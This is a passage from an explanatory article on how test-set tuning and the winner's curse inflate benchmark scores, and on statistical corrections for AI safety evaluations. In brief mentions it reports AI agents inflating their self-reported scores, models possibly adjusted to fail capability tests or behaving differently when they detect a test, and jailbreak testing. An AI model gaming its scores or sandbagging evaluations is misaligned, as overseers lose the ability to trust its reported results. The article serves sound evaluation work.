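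Xu and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the whole pool exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. For one tuning method on the mathematics questions, SIREN correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 42 of 44 cases, while the best prompt's score did so in 21.

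Those comparisons favour SIREN, because the reference value was the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. The weights in the main experiments were also nearly equal. A prompt with 35% accuracy received only about 11% more weight than one with 25%, so SIREN was estimating something close to the shortlist's average. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the difference between a good prompt and an average one, not from the winner's curse. When Xu and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own rule, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases.

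The best prompt's score did so well because the tuning had never used the pool, and the final choice compared only six or ten prompts on more than 1,000 items. SIREN with these weights would give a misleadingly low figure to a team that plans to deploy the single best prompt.

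## How much tuning inflates benchmark scores in practice

The majority-vote attack shows how far someone could deliberately inflate a score, but few researchers build models that way. Several studies have measured the effect of ordinary tuning on scores.

### Replications of well-known benchmarks

The first large checks for such inflation used test sets that researchers had reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Later, more accurate models tended to lose less, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because their makers had more earlier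 results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the replication's method of matching new ImageNet images to the old ones biased the comparison. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

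Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner check, because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition and on the private part only at the end, so the gap between the two estimates how much they overfitted. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions and found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had clearly larger gaps. Of these five, one had a non-random split, three had a public or private part with at most 209 items, and one had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

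### The Delft experiment

In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured the effect of tuning on the test set directly. They trained 36,000 models on five data sets: CIFAR-10, a small set of artificial signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each data set they used eight architectures (network designs), and for each architecture they repeated these steps 30 times:

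1. Draw a training set at random, with replacement, and split the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose 30 configurations at random. Each includes a learning rate, other training settings and a random seed for the starting weights.
3. Train one model with each configuration.
4. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare their scores on the test set.

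The difference in the last step is the gain from test-tuning. Because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, they estimate a model's true accuracy equally well. The two selected models are therefore equally good on average, and the average gain is entirely winner's curse. This is supported by results on CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000-image replication by Recht and colleagues, where the models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

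The table gives the range over the eight architectures, in percentage points. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test score over the 30 runs.

| Data set | Test items | Average gain from test-tuning | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 |
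| MRPC | 750 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and data set, the gain was smaller than the run-to-run variation. Often there was no gain. On CIFAR-10, the two rules gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same model. On MRPC, which has far fewer test items, this happened in only 13% of runs.

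Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation but not the gain from tuning, so comparing the gain with run-to-run variation understates its harm. On RTE, averaging 30 runs reduces the typical chance error from about 2.3 points to 0.4, while the average gain stays at 1.8.

### Rankings when one side tunes and when everyone does

Fregonara and colleagues then ranked the eight architectures on each data set by average score. When they tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals only on validation data, that architecture overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. When they tuned all the architectures on the test set, this happened in only 2 of the 40 cases. Both involved close neighbours, with a difference of 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. The top architecture stayed the same on every data set.

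Rankings from single runs were less stable, but test-tuning was not the main reason. Tuning all eight architectures on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs per run on average, depending on the data set. Between two runs that both used validation-tuning, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs changed order. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about rankings either way, because the architectures' scores were so far apart that only one architecture overtook another even with one-sided tuning.

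Fregonara and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set, but reasonable to compare models that were all tuned on the test set. They do not want to normalise tuning on the test set, and ask researchers who do it to say so.

### From a shift in the score to a false-alarm rate

The theory of multiple comparisons seems to predict much more inflation. If 30 configurations were equally good and their scores independent, the best would score about two standard errors too high. A 5% test that did not correct for the search would give a false alarm 79% of the time.

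A rough calculation, which is not from Fregonara and colleagues, puts their gains in the same units. Suppose a test-tuned model is really no better than a comparator that nobody tuned on the test set. Without tuning, its lead divided by the standard error exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases. If tuning raises the lead by δ standard errors, the false-alarm rate of the one-sided 5% test becomes approximately

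1 − Φ(1.645 − δ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A shift of half a standard error gives a rate of about 13%, and a full standard error gives about 26%.

For a model with accuracy p on n test items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the lead is the same if the two models have similar accuracy and their right-or-wrong results have a correlation of 0.5. With that assumption, the averages over the eight architectures give:

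| Data set | Average gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Shift in standard errors | Approximate Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 1.13 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 13% |
| RTE | 1.80 | 2.07 | 0.87 | 22% |
| MRPC | 1.28 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 24% |
| CoLA | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 17% |

Even a gain of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 more than doubles the false-alarm rate, because chance errors are also small with 11,040 test items.

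The approximation probably overstates the false-alarm rate somewhat, because it shifts the whole distribution of the lead upwards without changing its shape, whereas the best of several scores also varies less than a single score. For the better of two independent, equally good settings, it gives 14%, while the exact rate is 9.75%.

Picking the best of two to four independent, equally good settings would produce shifts of about this size. Trying 30 configurations has no larger effect partly because many of them, such as those with an unsuitable learning rate, perform too poorly to come first by luck.

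The other reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened for 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently. Models from a large random search on CIFAR-10 were also very similar. Each further try therefore adds little inflation, as with neighbouring thresholds.

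A large test set helps even when the models are not similar. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models simultaneously to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This assumes that researchers fix the models in advance and that each has an accuracy of 75.6%. Taking similarity into account raises the number of models about fourfold.

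If both sides tune on the test set, their gains partly cancel, and only the difference between the gains biases the comparison. On RTE, the top two architectures gained 1.26 and 1.57 points. The difference is 0.15 standard errors, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7%. Less of the bias cancels when one model gains much more from tuning. The weakest architecture on RTE gained 2.81 points, 1.55 more than the strongest. If two models were equally good, a difference that large in their gains would raise the false-alarm rate to about 19%. It did not affect the ranking here because the two architectures were nearly 15 points apart. The gains also fail to cancel if one company tries hundreds of settings and its rival tries three.

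### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The most important limit of the Delft experiment is that it used random search, which chose all 30 configurations without looking at any scores. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods which use earlier results, such as Bayesian optimisation or an engineer adjusting settings by hand, could overfit more. They tested a larger search on only one architecture, with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, and the gain was still small compared with run-to-run variation. The experiment also covered only image, signal and text classification.

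Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large collection of tuning results to see how often further tuning on validation data overfits. They found that such overfitting is more common than researchers had assumed, and that it is usually mild but occasionally severe.

AI agents that do machine-learning research are a more demanding case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a model, receives feedback from the validation set and decides what to try next.

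*AIRA_2* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions in which agents can win medals. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents that found ways to inflate their self-reported scores. The figure overstates the harm because choosing by test score is also subject to the winner's curse.

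### The winner's curse on 14 leaderboards

Selecting the top score on a leaderboard inflates it even if no company tunes on the test set. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026; not the group that developed SIREN) estimates this inflation on 14 language-model benchmarks. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven are above one point. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

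| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated overstatement (points) | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

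The two largest estimates come from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The number of models matters less than how many are close to the top. Tau2 Airline has only seven models, but five are in the top tier.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix software problems taken from 12 code repositories. Xu and colleagues used a snapshot from February 2026, which predates today's leading models. Two systems tied for first place in it. The estimated overstatement is 1.12 points for first place alone and 0.90 points when averaged over the two tied places. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

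To form the tiers, Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and recorded each model's rank. They took the middle 80% of each model's ranks as its plausible range and grouped neighbouring models whose ranges all shared at least one rank. Both leaders of SWE-bench Verified had a range from first to sixth. With the middle 95% instead, the top tier would contain 24 models. If a model's successes and failures tend to cluster by repository, the top tier might contain only four models, though 12 repositories are too few to estimate this reliably.

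The estimates treat the list of models as fixed, so they leave out any inflation from undisclosed variants. They also leave out leaked test questions and the chance that a model would answer differently if asked again.

### Why the bootstrap draws fewer tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement with an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark:

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, and keep every model's result on each. For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268 and N is 500.
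2. Find the model with the best score on these m tasks, and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat the first two steps 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

With m equal to N, this is the ordinary bootstrap, which fails when models are tied. If two models are equally good, one will usually still lead on the observed tasks by luck, typically by about one standard error. The ordinary bootstrap treats this lead as a real difference. The leader then wins most resamples without needing much luck, so the bootstrap underestimates how much luck contributes to winning. Its estimate averages only about 71% of the true overstatement in this case. More tasks do not help, because the lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

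Drawing fewer tasks makes the resamples noisier, so a lucky lead has less influence on which model wins. In theory, the method recovers the full overstatement for tied models if the number of tasks drawn (m) grows with the total number of tasks (N) while m/N approaches zero. With 268 of 500 tasks drawn and two tied models, it recovers about 81%.

The Reality Check can use the ordinary bootstrap because it subtracts each candidate's observed average, which removes lucky leads. The subtraction also removes real differences, which is right for testing whether any candidate beats the benchmark model but would overstate the winner's luck on a leaderboard.

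In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The m-out-of-N bootstrap reduced this bias to 0.21 points, and the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. The correction removes most of the average bias but little of the chance error in any one score, so the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

But a very small m can hide real differences. In another simulation, one of two models was truly 10 points better and the winner's curse was less than 0.01 points. On 500 tasks, the method subtracted about 0.2 points with m = 268 and 0.8 with m = 41. Across the 14 leaderboards, the chosen m gave a lower estimate for first place than any of the smaller values Xu and colleagues tried, which gave estimates of up to 1.9 points for SWE-bench Verified.

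Adding tasks is the surest way to reduce the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to cut the expected overstatement to half a point, and 10,000 to cut it to a quarter of a point.

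## Applying the corrections to AI safety evaluations

Choosing a test's settings on the evaluation data can lead to false assurance or false alarms in a safety evaluation, depending on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a system is unsafe, rejecting it declares the system safe, so choosing the settings that give the strongest evidence against the null makes false assurance more likely. If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, or has not changed, the same choice makes false alarms more likely.

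An evaluator can also choose a kernel to avoid finding a change. A company that tries ten kernels and reports the one that shows the least change in its model lowers the power of the test without raising the Type I error rate, so a real change is more likely to go unnoticed. Corrections for multiple tries don't help here because they are designed for analysts looking for a rejection.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator selects | Null hypothesis | A false rejection means | Valid approach |
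|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier with a false-refusal target | Decision threshold | The false-refusal rate is above the target | A classifier that refuses too much passes | Exact limit from calibration data; Learn then Test for several settings |
| Comparison scored by a language-model judge | The judge's prompt and cutoff | People would rate both systems equally safe | An equally safe system looks safer | Correct the judge with human labels not used to tune it |
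| Best of several safeguards | The safeguard | No safeguard beats the current one | The company adopts a useless safeguard | Reality Check or a successor; fresh data if the search was adaptive |
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | The method of drawing out the model's abilities | The capability reaches the danger level | A dangerous model is cleared | Require every method to score clearly below the level |
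| Test for a change in behaviour | The kernel | The behaviour is unchanged | An unchanged model is flagged | Fix the kernel in advance, split the data, or repeat the choice in every shuffle |

### A classifier with two limits

A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot should refuse few harmless ones. If the engineers set its threshold on 1,000 harmless calibration prompts and want 95% confidence that the false-refusal rate is at most 1%, they can let it flag at most four of those prompts, as calculated earlier.

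Raising the threshold to meet that limit makes the classifier more useful but less safe, because more attacks get through. The company therefore needs a second null hypothesis, such as that the classifier misses more than 5% of attacks. With 300 attack prompts, the engineers can reject this at the 5% level if the classifier misses no more than eight. A threshold has to pass both tests, so its p-value is the larger of the two. A threshold fixed in advance needs no correction. If the engineers search 20 thresholds for one that passes, they need to apply a Bonferroni correction or test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, as in Learn then Test.

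### A tuned language-model judge

Many safety evaluations use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. The evaluators write a prompt for this judge, choose a cutoff for its scores, and check how well it agrees with people. They then test the judge's verdicts as if people had given them.

The Reality Check cannot make such a test valid. If the judge favours long, confident answers, it does so in every resample, so the bootstrap treats this bias as a real difference between the systems. Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly, probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when there is little random disagreement. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combined several judges, used a held-out validation set and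 had two people score a random subset, yet the result was entirely false.

Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected gain = judge's average gain on all items + average of (human gain − judge's gain) on the labelled items.

Suppose a judge compares a new safeguard with an old one on 1,000 prompts. It rates only the new safeguard's answer as safe on 100 prompts, and only the old one's on 60. The gain is 4 percentage points, more than three standard errors above zero. People then label both answers to another 200 prompts. Compared with their labels, the judge wrongly favoured the new safeguard on 12 prompts and the old one on 6, a bias of 3 points towards the new one. Subtracting this bias leaves a gain of 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

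The correction needs labels that the evaluators did not use to tune the judge. The evaluators chose the prompt and cutoff because the judge agreed well with the tuning labels, so a bias estimate based on those labels is too low. Arawjo observes that tools for building judges rarely separate the tuning labels from the correction labels.

The method also needs a reasonably good judge. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. With plenty of unlabelled items and the best weighting of the judge's scores, a squared correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many human labels, while 0.2 is equivalent to only 1.25 times as many. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

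### The best of 20 safeguards

The following example is invented. A company tests 20 safeguards on the same attack prompts as its current one. The best of them blocks 3 percentage points more attacks, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The gain is two standard errors, which gives a naive one-sided p-value of 0.023. The corrected p-value depends on how similar the safeguards are:

| Assumption about the 20 gains | p-value |
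|---|---|
| Only one safeguard tried (naive) | 0.023 |
| Correlation of 0.95 between every pair | 0.05 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.37 |
| Any dependence (Bonferroni) | 0.46 |

If the gains are equally precise and positively correlated, the Reality Check gives a p-value between 0.023 and 0.37. A value near 0.37 is unlikely here because all the gains are measured against the current safeguard, which by itself produces a correlation of about 0.5 between them when all the scores are equally noisy.

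The gain itself is also unremarkable. The best of 20 useless, independent safeguards would lead by 2.8 points on average.

The Reality Check can do worse than Bonferroni when some gains are measured less precisely than others. If the other 19 gains were independent and had standard errors of 3 points, at least one of the 20 would exceed 3 points by luck 96% of the time, giving a p-value of 0.96. Hansen's standardised version brings the p-value back to 0.37.

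If the company designed later safeguards in response to earlier scores, none of these corrections is valid, and the company should test the best-scoring safeguard on fresh prompts.

### When the maximum is what the evaluator wants

*Elicitation* means drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. In a test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators look for the method that gives the highest score. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends running several versions of a model and using the best one. The highest score matters because someone might steal the model and train it further, many users will try many approaches, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates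 that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

An attacker would pick a good method, so the evaluator wants to know the largest θ_k, where θ_k is the model's true success rate with method k. The highest observed score estimates this value, but luck tends to inflate it. If five unrelated methods all have a true success rate of 30% on 50 tasks, the highest score averages about 37.5%, and the extra 7.5 points are all luck. If one method has a true success rate of 50% and the rest 30%, the highest score averages just over 50%, and nearly all of the gain over 30% is real.

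Picking a method on development tasks and scoring it on separate test tasks removes the upward bias from lucky scores, but can underestimate the largest θ_k. On average, the chosen method's test score equals its own θ_k, which is below the largest whenever the evaluator picked the wrong method. The highest observed score overestimates the largest θ_k on average, so reporting both scores gives a range that is more useful than either alone.

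A Bonferroni correction can be harmful in a safety evaluation. If the null hypothesis is that the model is harmless, the correction demands stronger evidence of danger the more methods the evaluator tries. A safer null hypothesis is that at least one method reaches the danger level, rejected only if every method scores significantly below that level. If some method does reach the level, a false rejection requires that method's own test to wrongly put it below the level, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many methods the evaluator tries.

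If the danger level is a 50% success rate on 100 tasks, a model would pass only if every method solved at most 41 of them. A model with a true success rate of 35% would pass about 91% of the time with one method and a little over 60% of the time with five unrelated methods. Adding methods therefore makes it harder to clear a harmless model without making it easier to clear a dangerous one. The guarantee covers only the methods that the evaluator tried.

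OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model withstands all n attempts to elicit harmful help. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. The same formula gives the chance of a false alarm among many useless candidates, but here the result is a real risk, so an evaluator should not apply a correction that removes it.

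### Testing whether a model's behaviour has changed

A safety evaluation may stop applying if the model changes afterwards. A test for such a change starts from the null hypothesis that the model behaves as before. Tuning the test on the same answers it examines produces false alarms, where the test rejects this hypothesis even though the model has not changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used the MMD test to compare answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. A provider can cut costs by storing the weights with fewer digits, which is called *quantisation*, and may not tell its customers.

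Gao and colleagues' kernel compares two answers only if they respond to the same prompt, and counts the positions where the texts match. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantisation and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, and two other kernels did worse. They compared the kernels on models with known changes before the audit, so the audit needed no correction for the choice of kernel.

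They did have to account for two other choices. First, they accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as faithful, and flagged a service only if it differed significantly from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate at the stated level for the same reason as requiring every elicitation method to fail. Second, they used up to three sets of prompts and flagged a service if it failed on any of them, so they tested each set at a third of the 1% level. The audit flagged 11 of the 31 services. At a 1% false-alarm rate per service, fewer than one would be expected by chance. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited provider whose services passed every test.

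A service that passes the test may still have changed, because the kernel cannot detect every difference. It had much less power against the switch to 16-bit weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models.

The same study found large MMD values between copies of one model on different serving software. Rejecting the null hypothesis in these cases is not a Type I error, because the distributions of answers differ. A null hypothesis of identical distributions is too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model, but it is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from drift within a model that keeps its name, and examines whether today's configuration is the one that was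 evaluated.

Providers may also try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. Its test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot recognise the audit.

*API-TAIL* (2026) widens the null hypothesis to include the many ways in which an honest provider might run a model. It works as follows:

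1. Score how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, relative to a typical answer.
2. Choose the temperature, a setting for the randomness of a model's answers, that brings the average score of the batch closest to zero.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Flag the service if the count exceeds a critical value.

The second step tunes a setting on the audited answers. The test remains valid because it repeats this tuning on every simulated honest batch, just as a permutation test can repeat a bandwidth search. For each of 16 to 19 honest configurations, the method finds the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the critical value. The researchers fixed the configurations and critical values before scoring any answers from the services.

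On 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The rate can exceed 5% because a real provider may use a configuration that isn't on the list. The list also drew on earlier knowledge of one provider, the model's developer. That provider's service passes only because the list includes a configuration similar to its own.

The wider null hypothesis reduces power. With 200 requests, 10% of them sent to a substitute, adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests detected nothing when they had to allow for the same configurations. *API-TAIL* had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, but 0% for one older model served by its own developer, even with 400 requests.

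### What developers and evaluators do now

Official guidance supports using separate data for choosing settings and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union, calls failure to separate them one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It also advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that they agree on the analysis before collecting data.

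The percentages are better suited to elicitation than to comparing safeguards. If the company in the earlier example tested its chosen safeguard on a quarter of the prompts, the standard error would double to 3 points, and the test would detect a true gain of 3 points only 26% of the time. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. It also does not cover tests of safeguards, of AI agents or of a model's tendency to misbehave, which are central to AI safety, though it says that many of its practices apply to agents.

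The guidance builds on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST opened the draft for comment from January to March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes the practices as voluntary. A companion document, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that NIST says often measure the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely than current techniques.

| Source | Separate data for choosing and reporting | Number of tries |
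|---|---|---|
| International Network guidance | Recommended, with three separate sets | Evaluators should record every setting tried |
| METR guidelines | Recommended, with development and test tasks | Not among the required contents of a report |
| AI Security Institute protocol | Calls for avoiding data leakage | Researchers share positive and negative results internally |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests | Partly, with attackers kept out of training | Not given with the results |
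| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 virology tests | Not described with the results | Not given with the results |

METR makes an exception to the separation. If a run on the test tasks fails for a reason that is easy to fix, such as a bug or a refusal, evaluators may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They may not use this discretion to lower the score. METR accepts this upward bias because it wants to avoid underestimating the model. It treats a development score far above the test score as a sign of overfitting. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

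OpenAI tests how well resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, carries over to new attacks. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacker model that it did not use to create training data, and it reports 95% confidence intervals. However, the attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which selects for attacks that those models fail. If two equally robust models each fail on 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, a test made up of attacks that beat the old model will show the old model failing every time and the new one only 10% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects low scores from its older models for this reason. The results are better evidence of how the new model handles known attacks than of how much it has improved.

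The right setting also depends on the claim. For an update to its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, which is typical of most use, and capability assessments at the highest, to get an upper bound. Each choice depends on the claim and not on the scores, so it causes no inflation.

Anthropic sets thresholds for notable results in advance. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the threshold for two long virology tasks is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The lower score is so close that choosing among a few model versions or prompts could determine whether it exceeds the threshold. No decision depended on it, because Anthropic already treated the model as capable of helping with known biological weapons. One passage of the card says that all the evaluations used the final version of the model, but another says that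 several scores come from an earlier version without refusal training.

The card also shows that changing the test software can reverse the order of two models' scores. On a set of virology questions with images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software. With the new software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but an evaluator who chose the software after seeing the scores could have reported either order.

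### What no correction can repair

All of these corrections account for chance in drawing items from a fixed source, so they cannot help if that source does not represent actual use. A safeguard's improvement on the benchmark can then be statistically significant even if the safeguard works no better in use. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The International Network's guidance adds that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

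Attackers make this worse because they choose their prompts after seeing how the safeguard responds. A classifier that misses 1% of the attacks in a benchmark may miss every attack from someone who has found one reliable way past it. Adding more benchmark prompts would measure the 1% more precisely but wouldn't reveal this weakness. Tests with attackers who adapt, like OpenAI's multi-turn conversations, give a better estimate of the real risk, but they cover only the strategies those attackers use.

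Contaminated items cause a similar problem. If a model has seen the test questions in training, its high score recurs in every resample, so the Reality Check cannot distinguish memorised answers from ability. The inflated score overstates danger in a dangerous-capability test and safety in a refusal test.

Near-copies among the items make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, were nearly identical to another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. If a benchmark consisted entirely of pairs of copies, the true standard error would be 1.4 times the usual estimate, and a 5% test of a single fixed safeguard would give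 a false alarm 12% of the time. Evaluators can fix this by resampling whole groups of related items, much as White resamples blocks of days, but only if they know which items are related.

Finally, a correction cannot make up for missing evidence. If a safeguard stops all of 50 independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still nearly 6%. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card a few days after publication, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

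### Fresh data or a correction

Fresh data, unlike a correction, give a valid test after an unrecorded or adaptive search and an unbiased estimate of the winner's gain. But they don't always give more power. Suppose one of the 20 safeguards in the invented example is truly 3 points better than the current one, the other 19 are no better, and the results are independent. The table gives the chance of selecting the good safeguard and showing at the 5% level that it is better. For Bonferroni, it gives the chance of finding the good safeguard significant.

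| Procedure | Attack prompts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 with a Bonferroni correction | Original set | 21% |
| Choose on one half, test on the other | Original set | 14% |
| Choose on the original set, test on a fresh one | Twice as many | 35% |
| Test all 20 on both sets with a Bonferroni correction | Twice as many | 51% |

The correction does better in both comparisons because it uses every prompt both to choose and to test. But it requires running all 20 safeguards on the new prompts, and it is valid only if the company fixed and recorded all 20 in advance. Few development projects meet that condition, which is the main reason to use fresh data.

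The usual reply is that fresh safety data are scarce. Experts have to write and grade questions about biological weapons, and publishing the questions makes them less useful. One of Anthropic's exercises paired five biologists with specialists in language models for 16 hours, an effort that a company can't repeat for every model version. Official help is limited so far. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* tests volunteered models on data that their developers never see, but its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video events.

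New test data is easier to get for some evaluations than for others. Attacker models can write new jailbreak prompts, and a company can sample new harmless requests from its daily traffic, so it has little reason to reuse old data to test a classifier's false-refusal rate. Expert-written tasks are harder to replace. A company can set a few aside for the final comparison and, until then, reuse the rest, recording every candidate it tries and correcting the results for the search.
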